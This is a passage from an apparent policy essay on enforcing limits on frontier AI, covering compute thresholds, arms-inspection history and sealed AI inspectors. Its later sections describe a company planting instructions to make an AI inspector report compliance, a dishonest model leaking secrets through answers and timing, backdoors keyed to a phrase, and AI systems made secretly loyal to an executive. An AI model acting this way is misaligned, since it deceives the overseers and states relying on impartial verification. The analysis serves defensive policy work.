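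### Paper safeguards and shared barriers

The main objection to legal promises is that a powerful operator can cancel them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump rescinded an October 2023 executive order on his first day back in office, and that Executive Order 14409 repeats some of its tasks. Forethought warns that the only American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time.

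The 2026 order includes its own safeguard, a clause stating that its review process does not authorise mandatory licensing. In *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, the law firm Linklaters considers the clause legally effective but points out that a president can easily repeal it.

Trump did not have to repeal the order, because it left the agencies' other legal powers intact. Within weeks, the government had held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* called the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion. Developers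 could not use the order to resist, because it gives them no rights enforceable in court. A promise not to use one power therefore protects people only if the government has no other power it can use to the same effect.

Defenders of safeguards can reply that a safeguard is harder to get around when several parties control it. If a shutdown command needs keys from three bodies, an official who wants to misuse it has to persuade or replace people in all three, or get engineers to rebuild the system. That takes time and gives more people a chance to refuse or to warn others. It would restore some of the protection that critics of enforcement fear losing when AI replaces human staff who could refuse orders. Forethought says, for example, that South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

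Splitting enforcement among several bodies protects against abuse to the extent that the bodies are independent. Suppose that three separate bodies monitor AI development, judge violations and stop them, and that each would go along with an improper order half the time. If they decide independently, the order succeeds one time in eight. But if one president can dismiss the heads of all three, they may all give in together, and the order's chance of success could stay close to one in two.

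The same barrier slows down legitimate enforcement. If each of the three bodies would independently act on a real emergency 90% of the time, all three would act only 73% of the time. Someone who mainly fears loss of control will therefore want a smaller quorum than someone who mainly fears domination. Rivalry between states makes joint approval difficult, but it could also make shared barriers stronger, because neither the United States nor China can dismiss the other's officials.

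A government that controls the engineers, the buildings and the chip factories could eventually remove almost any barrier within its own borders. The time this takes is useful only if a court, a legislature or the public can find out what is happening and respond.

### Leicht's proposal to divide security powers

In *Locked Down* (2026), AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the US government will take more control of frontier AI because the security risks are real and officials will not tolerate them. He expects this to happen one incident at a time, as officials overreach, critics force a partial retreat, and some of the new controls remain. He wants to strengthen the institutions that could respond.

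AI could make those controls last. Governments failed to restrict encryption software in the 1990s because it was easy to spread, but advanced AI depends on chips and data centres. Leicht thinks a government could use its best models to monitor chips and watch for anyone catching up. He therefore concentrates on dividing the government's security powers rather than trying to stop it from acquiring them.

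Within the executive branch, Leicht wants civilian agencies to keep a share of the work. Once information is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they have the expertise and clearances to handle AI, and outsiders cannot check the claim. An agency that sees every model first can also delay a release by taking longer to test the model, even if it has no formal power to block releases.

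Leicht also supports an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence about accidents but cannot regulate. It could tell the government what went wrong in an AI incident, so an intelligence agency would not investigate alone and act only on its own findings. He would protect whistleblowers too, including those on joint projects between AI companies and the government.

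Leicht wants Congress to pass a law soon, even an imperfect one, because laws written in a panic, such as the PATRIOT Act, tend to give the executive more power. He favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that provides for independent evaluators. He argues that if evaluators outside the government become better at testing AI than the NSA, officials will find it harder to justify moving the work into a secret agency.

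Events since Leicht wrote have been mixed. In October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* An intelligence chief leading AI policy is close to what Leicht feared, although the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is also a member and the announcement did not specify the group's authority. But civilian agencies still have a part. Later that month, the civilian standards agency NIST joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in publishing advice on AI agents that escape their operators' control, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

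Congress may become a stronger check. Democrats won both houses in November and have promised investigations, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may have to continue without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and the Democrats' majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes.

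Outside auditors are also gaining a role through a voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but it could still build the outside expertise that Leicht wants. The auditors will examine the companies' controls, but the accord gives them no role in checking how the government uses the models it sees early.

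Leicht admits that none of his measures is "government-proof under the most adversarial circumstances". He is counting on the many officials who don't want responsibility for AI and would gladly let someone else take it. That could work with officials who seize control because they are worried. A leader who wanted the power for himself would have no such reason to give it up, and the measures could hinder him only if Congress and the outside evaluators were already strong enough to resist.

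## How much activity must be watched

Leicht's measures would divide the enforcer's powers, but how extensive those powers need to be depends on how much activity the enforcer must watch. A law can limit monitoring to large AI projects, but this works only as long as dangerous projects have to be large.

### From chip factories to private messages

Inspectors would have the least activity to watch at chip factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and that probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Inspectors there would learn how many chips a company makes and who buys them. This information would be valuable to competitors, but it reveals almost nothing about private individuals.

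Large data centres are also easy to find, because satellites can spot one with more than 10,000 H100 chips by its size, electrical equipment and heat. An enforcer that only measures electricity use learns roughly when the owner trains models. If it examined the data as well, it could read the questions of the millions of people those chips may be serving. For training runs between MIRI's two limits, inspectors could see all the training data, which might include medical and bank records. The draft treaty would require their access to be logged and would restrict copying.

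Smaller clusters of chips may belong to universities, hospitals or start-ups. Satellites are little help in finding a cluster of 1,000 chips and no help in finding one of 100. MIRI proposes that authorities rely more on sales records, black-market monitoring and sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of chips. The enforcer would therefore learn about the purchases and business contacts of many organisations that have never trained a frontier model.

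Research is harder to watch, partly because an inspector has to understand code to know whether it breaks a rule. MIRI's draft would ban funding, teaching or publishing forbidden research as well as doing it, so enforcement would extend to lectures and journals. The number of people to watch depends on who counts as a potential violator. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers and that the main hardware companies employ about a million people. Millions or tens of millions more have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. But MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research it would ban.

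An enforcer that wanted to find forbidden research anywhere would have to search personal devices and communications, which MIRI does not propose. Such searches would also expose everything else in people's files and messages, and they might still miss a great deal of the research. Baker and colleagues warn that checking small-scale computing would require more precise and more intrusive methods, and that interviews and whistleblowers would be less reliable because few people need to know about a small project.

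### Why a fixed limit weakens

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, for example by improving a model's design or its training data. This algorithmic progress weakens any fixed limit on compute, because people can train better and better models without exceeding it.

Suppose that the leading developer pauses while a hidden project continues with a fraction *s* of the leader's compute. The project catches up when better algorithms have made up for the compute it lacks:

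months to catch up = months for the compute requirement to halve × log₂(1 ÷ *s*)

At the eight-month rate Carlsmith cites, a project with 10% of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, or the 27 months mentioned earlier. A project with 1% needs 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months.

Carlsmith gives the 95% confidence interval for Ho and colleagues' eight-month figure as 5 to 14 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the central estimate at 8.4 months. The estimate covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out the most recent systems. The paper also cites nine months for image recognition, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

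Newer estimates for language models differ too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, and estimates a yearly fall of about 3.5-fold. This includes gains from post-training, the training a model receives after its main run, but part of the calculation relies on only two families of models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds slower progress, with a total gain of about 3,360 times over roughly a decade, compared with 22,000 times in Ho and colleagues' estimate.

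| Estimate | Months for the requirement to halve | Months to catch up with 10% of the compute | Months to catch up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 | 15 | 31 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 6.6 | 22 | 44 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 | 27 | 53 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | about 10 | 34 | 68 |
| Ho and colleagues, 95% interval | 5 to 14 | 17 to 47 | 33 to 93 |

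These times apply to a hidden project that starts with methods as good as the leader's, keeps the same amount of compute and improves its algorithms at the historical rate, while the leader's best model stays the same. They exclude the final training run. A project with worse methods would need longer, and one that obtained better chips or used AI for much of its research could catch up sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that AI may automate this kind of research relatively early, because most of it is intellectual work.

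### What this does to MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's draft lets anyone train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP and bans training above 10^24 FLOP. The first limit is 1% of the second, so the last column of the table applies here too. After 53 months at the eight-month rate, or 31 months at the sixfold rate, anyone would be allowed to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

This would happen only if research continued at its old pace and nobody lowered the limits. MIRI wants to ban the research for this reason. It would also test models trained between the limits, partly to find out whether algorithms were improving despite the ban.

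The limit of 16 unmonitored H100s has the same weakness. Today, those chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but if the compute requirement halved every eight months, they could match the result of that run in about 46 days after 32 months. To keep the time needed at two years, the treaty body would have to lower the limit to eight chips after eight months and to one chip after 32 months. At the sixfold rate, the limit would have to fall to one chip in about 19 months. MIRI already says the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

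Lower limits would cover many more owners, because small clusters are more common than large ones. MIRI models cluster sizes with a Pareto distribution, with a few very large clusters and many small ones. Suppose that 100 clusters have at least 10,000 chips, and that the number of clusters above a given size doubles whenever that size halves. The cluster counts below are illustrative, but the costs are based on MIRI's price of $500,000 for 16 chips.

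| Smallest cluster the enforcer must find | Approximate cost of its chips | Clusters to watch in this example | When MIRI would aim to have registered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | $310 million | 100 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 chips | $31 million | 1,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 chips | $3.1 million | 10,000 | Day 100 |
| 16 chips | $500,000 | 62,500 | Year 2 |
| 1 chip | $31,000 | 1,000,000 | Never |

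Some owners would have several clusters, so there would be fewer organisations to watch than clusters. But an enforcer that kept up with an eight-month halving would have to watch twice as many clusters every eight months. MIRI concedes that if the historical trend continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and no "non-draconian" verification system could work for more than a few years.

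MIRI's limits have to fall because it wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability. A regime meant only to slow the frontier doesn't need falling limits, and can concentrate on a few companies as long as frontier projects keep growing. Baker and colleagues, for example, chose their definition of a large project to keep pace with frontier development, and they suggest that verifiers might even be able to ignore projects with fewer than hundreds of thousands of chips.

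The choice between these approaches depends on whether the world can cope when abilities that were once at the frontier become widely available. If defences against an older model's dangers are good enough, the enforcer can stop looking for people who train similar models. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even small-scale use of a frontier model might be dangerous, and most of their methods would not catch such use.

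### Watching ideas instead of chips

An enforcer could try to avoid watching ever smaller clusters by stopping the research that makes them dangerous. Carlsmith fears this would be worse. He guesses that a large coalition could use controls on compute to keep anyone from building the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and possibly considerably longer, if it tightened the standards as algorithms improved. But to be highly confident that no one was doing secret research, it would need a surveillance apparatus that he calls "much scarier" than the one for compute, even if AI helped protect people's privacy.

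Carlsmith is more optimistic about research bans within one country. Governments already prohibit some work on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks a serious effort to enforce such a law usually deters people. The harder problem is checking what another government allows. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite an international ban, because the ban had no effective means of verification. Carlsmith also worries that even if states all kept to their limits on chips, each would expect the others to continue algorithm research in secret, and would therefore do the same.

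MIRI hopes that a research ban could be fairly narrow, with little effect outside AI. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so the ban would start with publication and funding rather than with searches of people's homes. This might greatly reduce research, but it would not give rival governments the certainty that Carlsmith has in mind. MIRI accepts that a few researchers with common hardware could work on a new approach to AI without attracting attention.

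The number of people to watch also depends on how much compute research needs. If useful experiments require thousands of chips, the enforcer can concentrate on the people who have access to them. If a desktop computer is enough, the enforcer has to watch anyone with the necessary skills. A research ban can keep dangerous projects large, but it is easiest to enforce when the research it bans needs a lot of compute.

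### Whether small projects could keep improving

Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, which is one reply to this argument. Far fewer people would work on it, and they would have less compute for experiments and fewer published results to build on. If progress fell to half its old rate, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would need 53 months instead of 27 to catch up. At a quarter of the old rate, it would need almost nine years.

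Another reply is that small projects may gain much less from new algorithms than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved just 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result would halve about every 28 months. But 10^16 FLOP is a millionth of MIRI's lower limit, so the finding is more reassuring about hobbyists than about a secret project with thousands of chips.

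Developing new algorithms may not take many chips, however. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each of 36 innovations used in the main training of two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the innovations could still have been developed if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, whose limit of 16 unmonitored chips is twice his eight-chip cap.

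Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured at 2023 scale, counted logarithmically, to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which most language models now use. If a few innovations matter this much, the number that small teams could have developed is a poor guide to how fast those teams would progress. Barnett also found that the compute required for innovations that used significant resources doubled each year, which suggests that some research is moving out of reach of small teams.

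Concentrated progress makes the timing of a breakthrough harder to predict. MIRI cites a much lower estimate for the transformer, a 7.2-fold reduction in compute, but even that is about two years of average progress at once. An enforcer that lowered its limits gradually could suddenly find them much too high.

The case for searching private computers looks weaker than the case for finding hidden clusters. Hobbyists lack the compute for large experiments and may gain less from better algorithms. A secret state project with a tenth of the leader's chips is less limited in both ways, and the enforcer can look for it without reading everyone's messages. This could change if someone discovered a way to build powerful AI with little compute.

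### Measurements that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether algorithmic progress depends on scale by training models with old and new methods at several sizes, from perhaps 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP. If the new methods saved much less compute near 10^22 FLOP, MIRI's lower limit could stay in place for longer. Researchers could also extend Barnett's catalogue by estimating how much compute each innovation saved. If innovations from small teams provided most of the savings, limits on chips would do little without limits on research.

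A more direct test would be to give skilled researchers 16 H100s for a year, without access to other people's unpublished work, and then try their methods on larger models. If they halved the compute requirement, a project with 1% of the leader's compute would need almost seven years at that rate to catch up. A second team with AI research assistants could show how much automation shortens that time.

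The enforcer would also need a better estimate of how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a model that takes ten times as much today would take 27 months longer to fall below a given limit. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today, it would be almost nine years before anyone could train one with 10^22.

No one can know how much a pause would slow research until one happens. Inspectors could measure progress during a pause by regularly testing the models that developers train with permission, although this might miss secret improvements. A treaty could require the enforcer to publish those measurements before permanently lowering a threshold, so that it could not extend its surveillance just by claiming that algorithms had improved.

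## Whether inspection can be kept from becoming espionage

The more closely an enforcer monitors AI development, the more it learns about unrelated matters, such as a company's trade secrets or which intelligence agency uses a data centre. Weapons inspectors have had the same problem for a century.

### Why states refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so seldom agree to stop arms races that are expensive for both. Each state may fear that the other will cheat in secret, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see things that would help an attacker.

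In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. An agreement has to meet two requirements. The first is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out a small discount for the future, this means that in each period

chance of being found out × value of the agreement ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from the new weapons − cost of arming

The value of the agreement is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Suppose this is worth 20, and a year's secret work costs 2 and has a 10% chance of producing weapons worth 100. Before counting the risk of losing the agreement, the expected gain from cheating is 8, so deterrence requires at least a 40% chance of the cheat being found out. Success accounts for 10 of those percentage points, because a state that succeeds will reveal its new weapons to gain bargaining power. Inspectors therefore have to catch at least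 a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If the chance of success were 20% instead, they would have to catch 88%.

Inspection must also be safe for the state that allows it. The monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement, and the inspected state must prefer the agreement to expelling the inspectors and arming openly. No agreement is possible if inspection thorough enough for the monitoring state would reveal too much about the inspected state. This would happen if, for example, inspectors had to catch a third of attempts to break the agreement, but any inspection that caught more than a quarter would expose the state to attack.

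In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, however tempting it was to cheat. This result depends on the generous assumptions that inspectors cost little and never accuse an innocent state, although Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change much. It also depends on full access making detection certain, which is doubtful for AI research on a private laptop.

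How badly the two requirements conflict depends on how easily inspectors can recognise the banned activity and on what other secrets are nearby. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies and newspapers. Aircraft were harder to limit, since a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were. Coe and Vaynman chose their own cases, so the cases show that this conflict prevented some agreements but not how often it does so.

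A big data centre is easy to spot, but Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking one training run could discover how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. It left the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. Iraq had to declare what it had. Inspectors would check the declarations and report to the Council, which would decide whether to lift sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association.

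UNSCOM had the right to go anywhere at any time, but at first it had no regular budget. Governments lent and paid almost all of its staff and supplied much of its equipment, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM. UNSCOM also needed these governments' intelligence, because Iraq was hiding weapons programmes and moving the evidence around. The former inspector Scott Ritter said in an interview that "Saddam Hussein's bodyguards hide the weapons" (quoted in Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). So anyone who listened in on the bodyguards to find weapons would also learn how to reach Saddam.

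In January 1999, Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* reported in the Washington Post that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the US government confirmed part of the story, admitting that it had installed equipment at UNSCOM's request to intercept the Iraqi security services' coded radio messages. The US gave UNSCOM's leaders the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, had complained to the CIA in 1996 that his commission could not see the data from three of these joint missions.

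Accounts differ on why the United States wanted the rest. American officials called it a by-product of the search for weapons and denied working with UNSCOM to undermine the regime. Unnamed advisers to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, told Gellman that Annan was convinced Washington had used the operation to penetrate Saddam's security. Annan's spokesman then said he had no evidence that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence. Ritter claimed that nine CIA officials were with an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it, but CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* notes that he did not prove all his claims. Ekeus's account carries more weight because he had run UNSCOM for six years. In 2002 he publicly accused the United States of using the inspections to try to locate Saddam, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'*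 (2002).

A more serious allegation followed in March 1999, when Gellman (1999), citing unnamed officials and classified documents, reported that the United States had also spied through UNSCOM without telling it. UNSCOM's remote monitoring system covered more than 300 sites, and from March 1996 radio relays sent pictures from its video cameras to Baghdad. The American technicians who built the relays were allegedly intelligence operatives who hid antennas in them to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications. Most of these were ordinary military messages of no use to weapons inspectors.

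Ekeus did not believe that antennas were hidden in the relay stations, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and should have found them. The CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat the US government's earlier categorical denial. The government therefore neither admitted nor clearly denied the detailed allegation about the antennas, though it did confirm the radio intercepts.

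If the allegation is true, the usual precautions would not have helped. Iraq had agreed to the cameras, and the antennas would have worked even if inspectors had kept every secret they learned. Gellman's sources said that officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and decided to take it. The United States may not have gained much in return, since a senior intelligence official told Time that what it learned from its taps "helped us only moderately".

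UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which hired its own inspectors and trained people from more than 50 countries. Iraqi oil revenue funded UNMOVIC, so it could buy most of its own equipment. Governments could still give it intelligence but could expect none in return, according to the British Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*.

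Iraq dismissed UNMOVIC as a repackaged UNSCOM and kept it out until November 2002. War ended its inspections the following March, so the reforms were in use for less than four months. The reforms dealt with divided loyalties among the staff and borrowed equipment, but UNMOVIC still depended on governments for tips about where to look, and a government could choose which tips to share to suit its own purposes.

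Iraq turned out to have no banned weapons to hide, but Saddam still obstructed inspections of his palaces and his security office. Coe and Vaynman argue that he did so because he feared the United States would use the inspections to overthrow him, and they cite recordings in which he and his officials discussed that danger. They also claim that without this fear Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. This second claim is less certain, because the United States had been trying to remove Saddam for years and might not have been satisfied by proof that he had disarmed.

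### Three inspections or seven

States can also disagree about how much inspection is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two countries failed to agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

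Daley says that neither number of visits, three or seven, came from the science. If there were 70 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test, inspectors who chose at random would have a 4% chance of visiting the right place with three visits and 10% with seven. Neither number would catch many cheats unless the inspectors had other evidence of where to go. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept and how many foreign inspectors it would tolerate. American opponents of a ban could always describe some way of cheating, such as muffling a test in a large cavern, and demand enough inspections to rule it out.

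Daley expects the same argument over AI. A limit on training runs will always leave some possibility of evasion, such as splitting a run among several data centres. Politicians who dislike the agreement can use that possibility to demand more access, and the extra access makes the other side more afraid of spying.

### Iran and the IAEA

Even an unproven accusation of espionage can halt inspections. In June 2025, Iranian officials accused the IAEA of passing confidential information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists. Iranian media published documents they said came from Israel, but outsiders could not confirm that the documents were genuine. On 12 June the agency's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations. The next day Israel began bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists. Iran accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext and suspended cooperation in early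 July.

The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that nobody could really believe a report had caused the war. He said the report's findings were not new and that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. The agency had its own grievance, since it had reported in May that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents. Grossi's answer to the charge about the pretext is convincing, but it gave Iran no way to know what had happened to the scientists' names. Whoever kept a register of AI researchers, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would face the same accusation whenever someone on it came to harm.

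### Showing inspectors less

Some agreements try to avoid this problem by limiting what inspectors see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which lets it negotiate how inspectors look around. It may cover up equipment, remove papers and log off computers. It may also restrict laboratory tests to checking whether particular chemicals are present, or ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random. If it keeps them out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

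No member requested one of these inspections between 1997, when the convention took effect, and 2025, so managed access at a suspicious site has been tried only in exercises. Managed access would also need to change for AI. Staff at a chemical plant can log off their computers and still show inspectors the tanks and pipes, but in a data centre the computers hold most of the evidence.

A narrow measurement can sometimes replace a visit by inspectors. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections of its own factories. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaty partly to more limited inspections, including a sensor for one missile factory. The sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

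In nuclear arms inspections, a radiation detector can help confirm that a container holds a warhead, but its full readings could reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier hides these readings by sealing the detector and its computer in a box that shows only a green or red light. British and Norwegian researchers built and tested prototypes together.

Both sides then have to trust the box. The host worries that it will store or transmit the readings, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to turn green for anything. One solution is to build ten identical boxes. The inspector chooses one at random for the test and takes the other nine apart. A host that had rigged a single box would have only a 10% chance of that box being used. The box used in the test has to stay with the host, because it may now contain secrets.

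This works because the question is simple, such as whether the container holds more than a certain amount of plutonium. But no fixed measurement can show whether a company's code, data and records match its declaration, so someone or something has to read them.

### An AI that may give only an agreed answer

An AI inspector could read all of a company's code, data and logs but reveal almost none of what they contain. It could work in the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose, or in the jointly inspected data centre that Harack and colleagues suggest. The company would copy the material onto sealed computers. An AI model that both sides had accepted would examine it and return one of three answers: compliant, in breach or unresolved. The operators would then erase everything the model had read.

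Such an inspector could help meet both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, because it might catch more cheating than a human team while revealing very little that would help the other side in a war. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. They add that states may doubt its impartiality or fear that their enemy has infiltrated it, as happened to UNSCOM by many accounts. States could have similar doubts about an AI model, because although it has no nationality, somebody trained it and somebody else built the computers it runs on.

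| What both sides must trust | What the inspected side fears | What the verifier fears | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence | The AI asks for secrets it does not need | The company supplies false records | Comparison with hashes recorded by network taps |
| The model | It exaggerates breaches | It overlooks breaches | Both sides test the same copy |
| The hardware | It contains a hidden transmitter | It runs a different model | Random choice among identical machines, with the rest taken apart |
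| The output channel | The answer contains hidden secrets | The company alters the answer | Fixed answers at fixed times, signed by the machine |

The model is the hardest of these to check, because tests may miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in it. It can also be tricked without tampering. The company writes much of what the AI reads, so it could hide an instruction in its code for the inspector to report compliance. A human auditor would treat that instruction as evidence of guilt, but AI systems have sometimes followed instructions planted this way.

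The output channel is easier to analyse, because engineers can calculate the most it could leak. A choice among three answers carries at most 1.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. These small amounts add up. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to find a number between one and a million, so a verifier could discover exactly how many chips a company has by asking whether it has more than 500,000, then more than 250,000, and so on. At 100 such questions a day, a dishonest model could leak a 256-bit encryption key in three days. The timing of a reply can also leak information. If the AI may answer at any second within an hour, its choice of second can convey almost 12 bits.

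The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the answers, limit how often the verifier could ask them, and release each answer at a set time. These rules make the inspector less useful, because a one-word answer gives other governments little reason to impose sanctions and leaves the accused company with nothing to rebut. But a page explaining the AI's decision could leak thousands of bits of information. As a compromise, the AI could explain its decision only when it found a breach, and the explanation could be released only after people from both sides had read it inside the sealed room.

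Daley wants agreements to require what he calls filterability. The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he still calls it conjecture that a whole inspection regime could withstand a hostile state.

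He also warns that better AI helps spies as well as inspectors. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an intelligence agency combined them with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements. States have to consider what future AI might extract from data they hand over today. A sealed inspector can limit what it releases, but it cannot control what intelligence agencies collect elsewhere.

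It also would not have stopped the spying that Gellman described in March 1999, which depended on who installed and repaired the relays. Sensors and network taps would also need technicians. It would help if inspectors preferred their own staff and equipment, as UNMOVIC did, and the inspected side could insist on opening any device at random. Both precautions are available now, whereas Daley thinks states would first have to test AI inspection together. Scientists from many countries spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, and he doubts AI will allow that much time.

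States have some power to insist on these protections because they can refuse to let inspectors in, but a company usually cannot refuse its own government. A national regulator that began with a sealed AI and three permitted answers could later order the company to hand over the underlying records, and no rival state would be there to object. Domestic enforcement would therefore need a law that let only a court broaden the questions or unseal the AI, and the court would need its own engineers to check that nobody had done either without its approval.

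## Whether enforcement AI could secretly serve one party

A sealed AI inspector is useful only if the model inside it treats both sides alike. Someone might have trained it to favour a government, a company or a single executive. Researchers call such a tendency a loyalty, a term that refers only to the system's behaviour.

### Open loyalty, backdoors and secret loyalties

An enforcement AI is openly loyal if its published instructions tell it to obey, for example, the head of the agency that runs it. People can object to this before anyone uses the system, and a state can refuse to join the treaty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* accepts that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with open loyalties.

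Even an openly declared reporting line can affect an AI's behaviour in ways that its instructions don't state. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models on investment decisions, changing only the two sentences of their instructions that told them whether they reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The results suggest that models reporting to a chief executive favoured that person's own interests without being asked to. An AI inspector that reports to an agency's director might similarly favour the director's interests, although judging an investment is very different from judging a data centre.

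A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular signal activates. An AI inspector with a backdoor might clear any company whose files contained a certain phrase. It would do so even when the evidence of a breach was so obvious that clearing the company would expose the plot.

A model with a secret loyalty can work out for itself when and how to help its favoured party. It might report a breach that human inspectors had already seen, but overlook a similar one if the evidence was weak enough for the mistake to look innocent. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalty" only for systems that adapt in this way. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* instead describes a range, from models that respond to one signal with one fixed action to models that look for opportunities in every conversation and choose their own actions.

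The adaptive kind is still mostly a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged in *AI Integrity* that simple backdoors were already feasible but that models could not yet scheme on someone's behalf, though they might soon. The small number of known cases is only slightly reassuring because, as Banerjee points out elsewhere, victims of tampering rarely want to publicise it and attackers have no reason to.

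### How a loyalty could reach the enforcement system

In Forethought's main scenario, a company's AI systems have taken over most of its research and openly obey its chief executive. The executive tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation helps build its successors and gives them the same loyalty. Eventually the company supplies one of these models to an army or, for enforcement, to an inspectorate. The executive has to give the order only once, and few human engineers are still involved who might notice.

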